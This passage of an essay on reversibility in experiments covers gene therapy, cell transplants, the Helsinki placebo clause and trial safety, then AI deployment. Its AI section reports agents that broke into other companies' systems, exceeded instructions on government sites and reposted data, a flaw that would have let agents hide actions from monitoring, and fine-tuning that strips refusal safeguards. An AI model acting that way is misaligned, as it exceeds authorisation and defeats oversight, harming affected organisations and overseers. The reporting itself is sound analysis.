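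Some patients could try part of the result first. A patient with transthyretin amyloidosis could take a silencer for a year to find out how her body copes with very little of the protein. If she did badly, she could stop and would know not to have the edit. This is the closest that gene editing comes to the trial period Pugh values in DBS. It would not show whether she would react to the infusion or whether the edit would cut the wrong gene. It also seems unlikely to reveal the risk of the liver injuries, since silencers lower transthyretin greatly too. A trial period is impossible when the only available treatment is the permanent one.

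The risks and benefits of a permanent effect also depend on the patient's age. A harm that takes twenty years to appear is a small concern for a 78-year-old with a failing heart but a serious one for a four-year-old with Angelman syndrome. The older patient also benefits less from permanence, since a silencer might require only a few more years of injections.

### Cells that stay in the brain

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. The drug levodopa replaces some of the dopamine, but after several years it often causes involuntary writhing or jerking movements called dyskinesias. Doctors can usually reduce them by lowering the dose.

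In 2001 Curt Freed and colleagues published a trial of a one-time treatment for severe Parkinson's disease. They randomly assigned 40 patients to two groups of 20. In one group, surgeons implanted dopamine-producing cells from aborted embryos into both sides of the brain. In the other, they drilled holes in the skull but did not enter the brain. For a year, neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had received cells.

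The cells grew in 17 of the 20 patients, but the trial missed its main goal. Patients rated how much they had changed on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 0.0 with the cells and −0.4 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients aged 60 or under did improve on standard tests of movement.

The worst side effect appeared after the first year. By then, 33 people had received the transplant, including some from the comparison group who had chosen to have it. Five of the 33 developed involuntary movements that continued even when doctors reduced or stopped their levodopa. When levodopa alone causes such movements, doctors can adjust the dose, but they could not adjust or remove the transplanted cells. In a second controlled trial, published by C. Warren Olanow and colleagues in 2003, 13 of 23 transplant patients had involuntary movements while off their medicine.

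Researchers now grow the cells from stem cells, which lets them control more closely what they implant. In 2025 Viviane Tabar and colleagues reported a trial in 12 people in the United States and Canada, none of whom developed involuntary movements caused by the transplant over 18 months. The seven who received the higher dose improved by an average of 23 points on a 132-point movement scale when off their medicine. In Kyoto, Nobukatsu Sawamoto and colleagues treated seven people and assessed the benefit in six, four of whom improved when off their medicine. Scans showed no overgrowth of the cells. Involuntary movements increased, which the researchers linked to keeping patients on their usual doses of medicine.

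These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out the earlier problem. If the true risk were still 15%, as in Freed's trial, there would be about a 14% chance of no cases among 12 people. Neither 2025 trial had a control group. Freed's results show why one is needed, because a trial that followed only the younger transplant patients would have looked like a success. BlueRock Therapeutics, which makes the cells that Tabar's group tested, has since started a larger trial with sham surgery.

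### Very small trials

Many gene therapies are for diseases so rare that researchers cannot recruit enough people for both a treatment group and a control group. In *Vulnerability, protection and fairness*, Reckelbus, Van Steijvoort and colleagues (2026) explain that regulators then accept other evidence, such as a comparison with records of how untreated patients fared.

Reckelbus and colleagues also discuss trials in which each patient serves as her own control. For example, a doctor could switch a tremor patient's stimulator on and off to see whether her hand is steadier when it is on. If the stimulator did nothing, it would be as likely to look worse as better in each comparison, and it would look better in five out of five only about 3% of the time. One patient can provide fairly strong evidence about whether the treatment works for her. They note that irreversible treatments limit such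 comparisons. A patient who has had a gene therapy can be compared with her earlier self only once, and her disease may have changed in the meantime for other reasons.

Researchers therefore learn less from each participant when a treatment is permanent. They can accept this when the disease is predictable and the effect is large. Babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy usually died or needed a ventilator before the age of two. In 2017 Jerry Mendell and colleagues reported the first trial of the gene therapy now sold as Zolgensma. All 15 babies they treated were alive at 20 months without permanent ventilation, compared with 8% in earlier records. The FDA later approved the therapy based on a trial without a control group. Researchers could not draw such a confident conclusion from 15 people with transthyretin amyloidosis, because that disease progresses at very different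 speeds in different patients.

Small trials can also be unfair. Patients may have to live near one of a few expert centres or pay for repeated journeys during years of follow-up. Reckelbus and colleagues point out that a trial may be the only way for some patients to get the therapy. Families with little money may then avoid its risks but also lose the chance to benefit from it.

### Children who go first

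A parent has to decide for a young child, who will live with the result the longest. Birko and Zawati write that parents usually give permission, and a child who is old enough gives assent. Assent means that the child actively agrees, not just that she doesn't object, and her view should carry more weight as she matures. A baby with spinal muscular atrophy cannot give assent, and waiting until she could would usually have meant letting her die.

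Researchers might try to protect children by testing a treatment in adults first. The researchers in the 1999 liver trial recruited adults with milder disease, partly because they worried that the parents of dying babies could not freely refuse. Jesse Gelsinger, the 18-year-old who died, had been controlling his disease with diet and medicine, so he had much less to gain than a dying baby. Testing in adults first also fails when the disease kills in infancy or when only a developing brain can benefit.

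In the United States, researchers may generally expose children to more than a slightly raised risk only if the treatment could benefit those children directly. Scholars disagree about whether any phase 1 trial meets this condition. Birko and Zawati's review includes a paper arguing that such trials do not offer the prospect of direct benefit, because the researchers intend to study safety. It also includes a survey in which most of the US public thought that the possible medical benefits of phase 1 cancer trials in children justified the risks.

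When a child can have a treatment only once, the likely effect of the dose seems more important than the researchers' intentions. A dose chosen to be too small to help would give the child antibodies and expose her to risk without any benefit. Parents need to know whether the trial's dose is likely to help, especially since Birko and Zawati report that parents are almost never neutral about whether their child should join.

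### Whether a first trial should test for benefit

Harris and Gilbert argue that even first-in-human trials of irreversible treatments should test whether the treatments work, as well as whether they are safe. Someone who takes an ineffective dose of an ordinary drug can try something else later. A participant who uses up her only chance of a gene therapy has given up far more, so researchers owe her a reasonable hope of benefit and should find out whether she benefits.

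The main objection is that a first trial is usually too small to show whether a treatment works. Suppose half of untreated patients get worse within a year, and a new treatment cuts that to a quarter. Researchers treat ten people and decide in advance to call the result promising if no more than two get worse. A useless treatment would pass this test about 5% of the time, but the effective one would pass only about 53% of the time, so researchers who relied on the test might well abandon a treatment that works.

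A larger trial would fix this but would expose more people to a permanent treatment before anyone knew its dangers. A sham operation would make the results more reliable, but it would mean drilling into the skulls of people who could not benefit. Researchers would also have to start at a dose high enough that it might work, and a higher dose may be more dangerous. Participants told that the trial tests for benefit may also expect one, and the therapeutic misconception is already common.

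These objections are strong against requiring the first trial to prove that a treatment works, but much weaker against measuring its effects, which adds little risk if the tests are simple. Researchers can also choose a starting dose that animal studies suggest might help, and recruit people who have few other options. Mendell's group gave three babies a low dose and twelve a higher one, of whom eleven learned to sit without support. The high dose put each baby at greater risk, but a trial that gave all 15 the low dose could have wasted their only chance of the treatment.

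Sometimes researchers can quickly learn whether a treatment does what they designed it to do. The phase 1 trial of nex-z could show without a control group that the treatment lowers transthyretin, because transthyretin does not fall by 89% in a month by itself. The trial could not show that patients would live longer, and the eplontersen results are a reason not to assume it. Eplontersen also lowered transthyretin greatly, but in a trial of 1,432 patients it did not clearly reduce deaths and other cardiovascular events. If nex-z turns out the same way, its patients will not be able to stop treatment as eplontersen patients can, because nex-z is given once.

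## What research rules require when harm may be permanent

When a treatment is permanent, research rules can protect participants only before they receive it or by making up for any harm afterwards. The Declaration of Helsinki, the code of the World Medical Association (WMA), sets no special limits for such treatments and mentions irreversible harm only once, in a paragraph about placebos.

The current Declaration of Helsinki (WMA, 2024) normally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. If no proven treatment exists, they may compare the new one with a placebo or no treatment. If one does exist, they may withhold it only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if participants will face no additional risk of "serious or irreversible harm" as a result.

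This limit applies only to harm from missing the proven treatment. An ethics committee weighs harm from the experimental treatment, even permanent harm, against the importance of the research, as it does any other risk. A trial may therefore ask someone to accept a new operation that could paralyse her, but it may not ask her to take a placebo if missing the proven treatment could do the same. The difference makes some sense, because the operation might help her more than anything else would, whereas researchers already know of something better than the placebo.

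### How the placebo clause changed

| Version | May researchers use a placebo when a proven treatment exists? | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | No, every patient should get the best proven method | |
| 1996 and 2000 | No, only when there is no proven method | |
| 2002 | Yes, for scientific reasons or for a minor condition | No additional risk of serious or irreversible harm, but only for minor conditions |
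| 2008 | Yes, for scientific reasons | No risk of serious or irreversible harm |
| 2013 | Yes, and they may also use a less effective treatment | No additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from missing the best treatment |
| 2024 | Yes, and they may also use any treatment other than the best | The same |

The dispute over placebos began with trials in the 1990s that tested whether a short course of the drug AZT could stop mothers in poor countries from passing HIV to their babies. Some women received a placebo, although a longer course was already known to work. Critics objected that researchers could not have done this in a rich country. *On the 2008 Revisions to the WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (Kuroyanagi, 2009) describes the drafting that followed. A 1999 draft by Robert Levine would have let researchers use a placebo simply because it was efficient, provided the trial did not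 measure death or disability. The draft was withdrawn after nearly half of the WMA's ethics committee opposed it.

The words "serious or irreversible harm" first appeared in a note of clarification, which the WMA published after researchers complained about the strict 2000 version. The note listed two circumstances joined by "or", so a good scientific reason was enough by itself. The limit on harm applied only to trials for minor conditions, so on a literal reading the note protected people with a mild rash better than people with heart disease.

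The 2008 version fixed this by requiring both a scientific reason and the limit on harm. Brazil and South Africa still wanted to delete the exception. Kuroyanagi, who attended the drafting meetings as a lawyer for the Japan Medical Association, says that the American Medical Association then proposed adding a warning to take "extreme care" against abuse. Three-quarters of those present accepted the text, but Brazil and South Africa did not.

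The 2008 version also barred "any risk" of such harm, which was too strict because a person with severe asthma runs some risk of serious harm even on the best treatment. Since 2013 the clause has covered only the additional risk from not receiving that treatment.

### The trouble with "or"

A participant must face no added risk of "serious or irreversible" harm. Read literally, this covers both temporary serious harm and minor permanent harm. If the drafters had written "and", it would cover only harm that is both serious and permanent.

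| Harm from missing the proven treatment | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A month of severe pain | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A faint scar | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A week of sneezing | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither "or" nor "and" seems right in every case. With "or", researchers could not give a placebo cream to people with acne if the proven cream would have prevented one faint scar. With "and", they could leave people in agony for a month, as long as it was temporary. The second mistake is much worse, so the drafters were right to choose "or".

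Even specialists often write "and" where the clause says "or". Wiesing's (2022) slides for a WMA meeting, *The Declaration of Helsinki in the bio-ethical literature*, quote the clause correctly and then summarise it as "no risk of serious and irreversible harm". *A defense of surgical procedures regulation* does the same. *A call to revise the Declaration of Helsinki's placebo guidelines* describes the permitted harm as minor or reversible, which amounts to the "and" reading because it would permit a month of agony, a serious but reversible harm. These may be slips rather than considered interpretations, but an ethics committee that worked from one of these summaries could approve a trial that the clause forbids.

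WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) gives the drafters' reasons for the latest changes. They replaced "less effective than" with "other than" the best proven treatment because a treatment can also be inferior because of its side effects. They do not explain the "or", although a regional meeting in São Paulo was devoted to placebos.

Drug regulators mostly avoid the problem by counting permanent harm as "serious". For *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, Skierka and Michels (2018) sent 93 regulators a questionnaire about the 2008 version, and 32 completed it. Asked to define "serious harm", fourteen mentioned persistent or significant disability, twelve mentioned life-threatening events and six mentioned a hospital stay. Skierka and Michels did not ask what "irreversible" adds. Ten regulators said they accepted placebos if the only burden was temporary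 discomfort. Skierka and Michels add that the usual definitions leave out psychological and social harm.

*Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports the view of a critic of the declaration, who would allow placebos that cause neither irreversible damage nor considerable suffering. This standard seems better than either reading of the declaration, because it protects people from temporary agony without ruling out a placebo over a faint scar, which few would call "damage".

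Rewording the clause would not settle how likely the harm must be. Suppose that going without a blood-pressure pill for eight weeks gives each participant an extra one-in-20,000 chance of a stroke. In a trial with 200 people on placebo, the chance that the missing pill causes even one stroke is about 1%. A strict reading of the clause still forbids the trial, because the clause bars any additional risk. Wiesing calls this an absolute limit and thinks it conflicts with the declaration's general rule, which lets researchers weigh risks against the importance of a study. The two rules can coexist, since a committee can weigh risks up to a ceiling. But a ceiling of zero is implausible, because people accept larger risks when they drive to the clinic.

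Researchers can often avoid the dispute by designing the trial differently. Skierka and Michels list several designs that international drug guidelines allow even when the proven treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. In an add-on trial, everyone receives the proven treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. In an early-escape trial, a participant who gets worse can leave the placebo group and receive treatment, but this would be little use in a disease that can blind people overnight.

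### Reversibility in the first human trials

Before a first-in-human trial, researchers give the drug to animals, usually at several doses. They kill most of the animals at the end of dosing and examine their organs. They may keep others, called the recovery group, alive for some weeks without the drug to see whether any damage heals.

ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, says in its guidance on animal studies that researchers need such a group if the drug causes severe damage at doses close to those people would take, or if doctors could detect the damage in people only at an advanced stage. They do not need one if existing knowledge already shows whether the damage would heal. The animals usually do not have to recover fully if they show a clear trend towards recovery and scientists have good reason to expect it to continue.

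Recovery groups are small, and a study in monkeys might include only four animals at the highest dose. If the damage is permanent in a quarter of animals, there is a 32% chance that all four recover. Monkeys also cannot report whether their memory or mood has returned to normal.

Reversibility affects the starting dose. In guidance from 2005, the FDA told researchers to take the highest dose that did no significant harm to animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and normally divide by at least ten for safety. They should divide by more if the harm at higher doses is irreversible, hard to monitor or comes without warning signs. They may divide by less if the harm is easy to monitor, predictable and reversible.

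The rule for cancer drugs is looser, because the patients are very ill and a tiny dose would probably not help them. ICH's guidance for these drugs allows researchers to start at one-sixth of the highest dose that was not severely toxic in animals such as dogs or monkeys. A dose counts as severely toxic if it kills animals, threatens their lives or causes irreversible damage. Researchers may therefore base the starting dose on one that made animals quite ill, as long as the animals could recover.

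The same considerations limit how far researchers raise the dose. They can carefully raise it toward a level that lowers patients' white blood cell counts, because a weekly blood test shows the fall and the count usually recovers when they stop the drug. They can raise the dose much less freely if the drug damages the retina, since a patient may not notice until she has lost part of her sight.

Once the trial starts, researchers can treat one participant first, often alongside another who receives a placebo, and wait before treating the rest. They also write stopping rules in advance. Under the European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline, researchers testing a drug in healthy volunteers should stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe reactions that don't meet the definition of serious.

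These precautions protect fewer people when harm takes longer to appear. If a permanent treatment causes illness after six months and researchers treat one new participant each month, at least five more people will have received it before the first falls ill. Waiting six months between participants would prevent this, but treating ten people would then take four and a half years.

### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412 and two others a placebo. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped to use the antibody against leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The antibody activated T cells, which help run the immune system, by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface.

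Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, reported the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year. Within 90 minutes the men had headaches, nausea, pain and fever. Their immune systems were releasing huge amounts of signalling chemicals, a reaction called a cytokine storm. Within a day all six were critically ill with failing organs. All survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

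TeGenero had apparently been cautious about the dose. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, equivalent to about 16 in a person. A tenfold safety margin would have allowed a starting dose of 1.6, but the company chose 0.1, which was 1/160 of the human equivalent.

A different calculation would have revealed the danger. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

$$\frac{C}{C + K},$$

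where $C$ is the drug's concentration in the blood and $K$ is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For TGN1412, $K$ was about 1.9 units (nanomoles per litre), and the men's dose produced a concentration of about 18.7. The antibody would therefore have occupied around 91% of the receptors, close to its maximum possible effect. To occupy only 10%, the researchers would have needed a dose about 90 times smaller.

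An expert group led by Gordon Duff investigated for the British government. It recommended that researchers testing such drugs also work out the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, and start from the lower figure when the methods give different doses. Researchers in Russia later gave volunteers the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, without causing a cytokine storm.

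Recovery groups could not have helped, because the monkeys had no serious reaction to recover from. In 2010 David Eastwood and colleagues traced the difference to a type of memory T cell that carries CD28 in people but not in those monkeys. Animal studies can reveal a harm, and whether it reverses, only if the animals can have it.

The researchers began the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the antibody before the first fell ill. Treating one man first and waiting a few hours would probably have spared the other five. A stopping rule could not have spared anyone, because each man was due only one dose and had already received it.

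Waiting a few hours after the first volunteer's dose protects the others only if the drug causes a fast reaction. In January 2016, in Rennes, France, researchers gave volunteers repeated daily doses of a drug called BIA 10-2474. More than 80 people had already taken it in smaller amounts without serious harm. One man in the highest-dose group went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and he later died. The next morning, before they understood how ill he was, the researchers gave the other five men in his group another dose. Four of the five developed neurological symptoms. Waiting a day after the first man's first dose would not have revealed the danger. A rule to stop dosing whenever a volunteer went to hospital, until doctors knew why, would at least have spared the other five men the last dose.

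### When researchers make volunteers ill on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, usually to test a vaccine or a drug. They have done this with colds, influenza, cholera, typhoid and malaria. Because the volunteers are healthy and have nothing medical to gain, the disease must usually be one that doctors can reliably cure or that passes by itself without lasting harm. In guidance issued in 2016, the World Health Organization advised against such trials when a disease often kills, has a long and uncertain incubation period, and has no treatment.

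These alternatives match Pugh's two senses of reversibility. Malaria has full-blooded reversibility, at least when researchers choose a strain that common drugs kill. They check the volunteers' blood at least once a day and treat the infection as soon as parasites appear. A cold has only reversibility simpliciter, which is acceptable because a cold is mild. An infection that caused three months of agony would not be acceptable merely because it always ended.

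Healthy volunteers also have the most to gain from reversibility, because reversing the effects of a challenge trial returns them to good health. The seriously ill patient in the earlier example gained little from stopping treatment, because she was still ill. It is therefore reasonable to require reversibility in challenge trials and to relax that requirement for dying patients.

A new cure can make a challenge trial acceptable. Hepatitis C can last for decades and destroy the liver, so infecting volunteers with it was long considered unacceptable. Drugs now cure more than 95% of patients within about three months, and some researchers have proposed challenge trials to help develop a vaccine. A volunteer would still depend on the drugs working for her and on someone making sure she took them.

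The COVID-19 challenge trial in London in 2021 was a hard case for these conditions. Researchers infected young, healthy adults with the virus when no drug could reliably cure it and nobody knew how often symptoms lasted for years. They relied on the low risk of severe illness at that age. Eighteen volunteers became infected and none became seriously ill, but many lost some of their sense of smell, and in a few it had not fully returned after three months. Calling an infection "self-limiting" predicts how most people will recover, and that prediction was less certain for a disease that had existed for little more than a year.

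### Watching for harm that comes later

Researchers who cannot reverse a gene therapy can at least look for delayed harm. In guidance from 2020, the FDA recommended following participants for 15 years if the treatment inserts genes into chromosomes, for up to 15 years if it edits genes, and for up to five years if it uses an AAV vector. Follow-up normally includes an examination at least once a year for the first five years. After that, a yearly telephone call or questionnaire may be enough.

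These periods reflect how likely a treatment is to cause delayed harm, and how long such harm usually takes to appear. The virus that caused the childhood leukaemia cases inserts itself into chromosomes, which AAV vectors rarely do. But an AAV therapy may keep working in nerve cells for decades, so five years of follow-up will miss any harm that appears in the tenth year.

European law also requires companies that seek approval for a gene or cell therapy to plan how they will monitor its safety and benefits. They must keep records that trace each product to the patient who received it for at least 30 years after the product's expiry date. If doctors discover a danger twenty years later, they should be able to use these records to find the patients at risk, even if regular check-ups have ended.

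Monitoring matters most when early detection improves treatment. Chemotherapy put three of the four children with leukaemia into remission, but the fourth died. When nothing can be done about a harm, monitoring a participant mainly helps other people, because researchers can avoid giving them the same treatment.

Reckelbus and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidance on gene and cell therapy trials does not require sponsors to pay for travel to follow-up visits or to offer visits near participants' homes. A participant who cannot afford the journey loses the protection of follow-up, as does one who chooses to withdraw.

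### Who helps after the trial

Researchers look for harm in follow-up studies, but others may have to treat it. The declaration requires researchers to ensure appropriate compensation and treatment for participants harmed by the research. Before a trial begins, researchers and sponsors must also arrange continued access to any treatment that proves beneficial and reasonably safe, for participants who still need it.

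The rule on compensation dates from the 2013 revision, and *The revised Declaration of Helsinki* (2016) counts it among that revision's four substantial changes. The 2024 revision changed "should" to "must" in the rule on access, though an ethics committee can approve exceptions. Wiesing reports a complaint that the 2013 version had dropped an earlier promise of "other appropriate care", and the 2024 text does not restore it. Someone whose implant never worked may therefore get no help from either rule, even though the hardware in her head still needs attention. She has no beneficial treatment to keep, and she may be unable to show that the trial harmed her.

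Harris and Gilbert argue that support is often missing. Many people wrongly believe that a trial's insurance will cover participants' later needs. Participants usually have to rely on their own health insurance or the public system, and on the goodwill of a sponsor that may no longer exist. Health insurers may exclude first-in-human or high-risk treatments, or refuse to pay if a participant has modified the treatment. Harris and Gilbert had planned to call for wider trial insurance, but discussions with insurers convinced them that this would achieve little by itself.

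They slightly overstate the gap in claiming that no regulations or guidance cover support after a trial, since the declaration covers some of it. They also suggest that missing support may invalidate consent. That seems right if a participant wrongly believed she was insured and researchers let her go on believing it. If they told her plainly that nobody would pay for later care, her consent could be valid, but an ethics committee should still ask whether it is fair to offer her those terms.

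Their proposals include a register through which participants can find one another and campaign together, trials designed with later needs in mind, and a second round of consent or an interview when the trial ends. The interview would cost little and could correct the mistake about insurance, though it would be better to correct it at the start of the trial. None of these steps pays for care, which is harder to do.

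People may need support even after a treatment has worn off. *When the Trial Ends* (Jacobs, Murphy-Beiner et al., 2023) discusses a trial of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, in 20 people whose depression other treatments had not helped. Within six months, a third of those who responded were ill again. One participant, Ian Rouiller, was well for about three months after a lifetime of depression. He became desperate as his symptoms returned, and he had no legal way to take the drug again until he joined another trial four years later.

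Such a patient may score the same on a depression scale as before the trial, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that he is worse off, because he now knows that relief exists and that he cannot have it. They count this as a harm to his dignity and emotions. One objection to offering him more of the drug is that one small trial cannot show that repeated doses are safe. They reply that doctors need less evidence to decide what to try next for one patient than to set a standard treatment for everyone, and that his own response is highly relevant when everything else has failed. Some participants might need psychotherapy more than another dose. *Participant experiences and recommendations for psychedelic clinical trials and future treatment delivery* reports interviews in which everyone said they would have benefited from organised support after the study, and most also wanted further access to the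 treatment.

### Whether care and money can replace reversal

In the earlier example, the permanent treatment was worth +1.2, with a 40% chance of harm. Suppose that good medical care and compensation would improve a harmed participant's life from −12 to −6. The treatment is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-6) = +3.6.$$

The option to stop would have raised it to +5.6, so care and money provide a little over half the benefit of reversal. To match reversal, they would have to bring her back to −1.

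How much compensation can restore depends on the harm. Money can replace lost wages almost completely. If a participant loses her sense of balance, physiotherapy and a wheelchair-friendly home can help her do some of what she could do before. If the treatment has impaired her thinking or killed her, compensation mostly helps her family. An ethics committee should therefore give a promise of compensation some weight when the likely harms are physical and treatable, and very little when they are not.

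She also has to receive the help. If there is only an even chance that the sponsor will still exist when she needs it, the average outcome of a harm is −9, and the treatment is worth only +2.4. This worry is realistic, since TeGenero became insolvent within months of its trial and had insurance of only £2 million for all six men. It would be reasonable to require sponsors of permanent treatments to put money into a separate fund before the first dose, so that the money would survive their bankruptcy.

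Proving what caused the harm is another obstacle. The men in London fell ill together within 90 minutes, so nobody seriously doubted that the antibody was responsible. But if a participant with a progressive brain disease loses her memory eight years after a gene therapy, nobody may be able to tell whether the therapy or the disease caused it. A scheme that pays only for proven injuries would leave her with nothing. A scheme could instead pay for the care of any participant whose condition might be due to the treatment. This would cost more and would sometimes cover care needed only because of the disease, but the sponsor would bear the financial risk of the uncertainty instead of the participant.

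Some countries do not guarantee even the narrower kind of scheme. In the United States, federal rules generally require consent forms for research with more than minimal risk to state whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but they do not require researchers to provide either.

Guaranteed compensation might tempt committees to approve trials that are too dangerous, because anyone harmed will be paid. That is a reason for committees to judge first whether the risk would be acceptable without compensation. Guaranteed compensation should also make sponsors more careful, because they will have to pay for the harm they cause. A participant who freely accepted the risk and was harmed would still have a claim to care, since other people will benefit from what researchers learned from the trial.

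## Which experimental uses of AI can be undone

An AI developer can offer a model in two main ways. It can host the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of a model published this way, called an open-weight model. The developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one. In both cases, whether the use can be undone also depends on what the model has already done.

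### Switching off a hosted model

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a company hosting a model can watch for misuse, cut off users, update safeguards or withdraw the model. The company can also restore an earlier version. In one respect this works better than switching off a brain stimulator, because the stored copy is identical to the model people used before, while electrodes scar the tissue around them. The model itself therefore has what Pugh calls full-blooded reversibility.

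Restoring an earlier version of a model may not undo its effects on people. Suppose a bank updates the hosted model it uses to assess mortgage applications, and the new version wrongly rejects a woman who can afford the loan. The bank can restore the old version within an hour and approve her application the next day, but she will still have lost the house if the seller has accepted another offer in the meantime.

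Under the EU's AI Act, companies may test high-risk systems on people in real conditions only if the system's decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. Participants may withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted, but, as in a medical trial, withdrawing doesn't affect what has already been done. The rule would prohibit a test in which nobody could overturn the bank's rejection. It is less clear whether it covers the lost house, since the bank can reverse its decision without undoing that loss.

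### Tests that reached other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily halted development, and in September it paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had also gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case, they found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

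The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. Being able to stop was valuable here because the agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, and the company fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October.

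OpenAI's pause in training did not undo what its agents had already done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations may have to search their records and replace their passwords, however long OpenAI stops training. The information the agents reposted was already public, so reposting it did little harm. A pause would have stopped the agents equally well if they had posted medical records instead, but nobody could have been sure of finding every copy, and people who had read the records could not have forgotten them.

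A developer also has to notice a problem before stopping it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the patches. Doctors likewise have to notice that a treatment is slowly harming a patient's memory before they can stop the harm.

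### Weights that anyone can copy

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still get the model from someone who kept it. The developer also cannot reliably repair an open-weight model, because users have to choose to install the new version, whereas a company that hosts a model can fix a fault for everyone at once.

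Publishing weights therefore resembles giving a one-time gene therapy. But a gene therapy stays in the participant who received it, while weights can spread to anyone, and people can alter them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that researchers fine-tuned models on as few as ten unrelated examples and defeated some of the best methods for making them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Once one skilled team does this and shares the result, thousands of unskilled people can use it.

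Developers can take a more durable precaution by removing dangerous material from a model's training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this protects against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also make the model worse at useful tasks. It doesn't help if a user supplies the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine.

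Published weights may last indefinitely, but the danger from them can shrink. A model that is good at finding security flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as companies fix those flaws. Similarly, the lesions surgeons make are permanent, but many of the side effects fade. However, nobody controls when the danger from a model ends, and it may never end if the model helps people make a weapon that nobody can defend against.

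### When people come to depend on a system

Some AI systems are easy to switch off at first but become harder to give up. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how this could happen in an organisation. Managers cut staff, employees forget the procedures for unusual cases, and engineers build other software that depends on the system's output. Each change makes it harder to go back, even if the organisation adopted the system only provisionally. The paper's account is theoretical and does not measure how quickly this happens.

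A hospital that uses AI to decide which scans doctors should read first could easily return to its old method after a month. After five years, the staff who used to sort the scans may have left without anyone training replacements, so switching the system off could delay urgent diagnoses. The harm would come from stopping, as it does when a patient who has come to depend on a brain stimulator has a withdrawal crisis after it stops.

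Unlike the patient, the hospital can fairly easily keep the option to stop using the AI. Staff could sort scans by hand one day a month, so that enough of them remember how. This would take some time, but staff would also learn whether the hospital could still manage without the AI.

Bergen (2015), in *Reversible Experiments*, says that a technology is reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable consequences. He studied plans to bury radioactive waste, and argued that switching to another method would now be hard because institutions, regulations and habits of thought had developed around burial. Each of these is difficult to change, and changing one often requires changing others. He adds that a technology could in theory become this hard to abandon before it is in wide use. A government might therefore find it hard to abandon an AI system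 that has not yet started work, if the government has already rewritten its rules and closed the office the system was meant to replace.

Open weights protect users against one danger of depending on an AI model. The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw it from a hospital that needs it, much as Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, but a hospital with its own copy of the weights can keep the model running.

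### Technology as a social experiment

The organisations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in any experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is often an experiment on society and should meet conditions like those for experiments on people. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks.

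Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Better forecasting helps, but van de Poel thinks surprises will remain, so he recommends introducing technologies gradually and adjusting them as their effects appear.

He does not think everyone affected must give informed consent. It may be impossible to identify them all, and requiring each person's consent would let anyone veto a technology no matter how much it benefited others. In medicine, the person who consents usually bears the risk, whereas an explosion at a chemical plant endangers everyone nearby. He also argues that the information people would need for informed consent may not exist. This reason is weaker than the others, because people can validly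 consent to a first-in-human trial if researchers tell them what is still unknown.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested in an engineering textbook that a group representing the people affected could consent for them. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous is too strict, and he doubts that a majority's approval would still be consent. He would instead require approval by a democratically legitimate body. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, he would also require that those affected be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw from it. He adds that vulnerable people need extra protection and that the hazards and benefits must be shared fairly.

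These are among 16 conditions that van de Poel drew up after studying the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and US research rules. Others require experimenters to monitor and contain the risks, scale up gradually, avoid locking society into the technology, and be able to stop the experiment. They should also avoid irreversible harm where possible and compensate people when it occurs.

### Testing the conditions on a release

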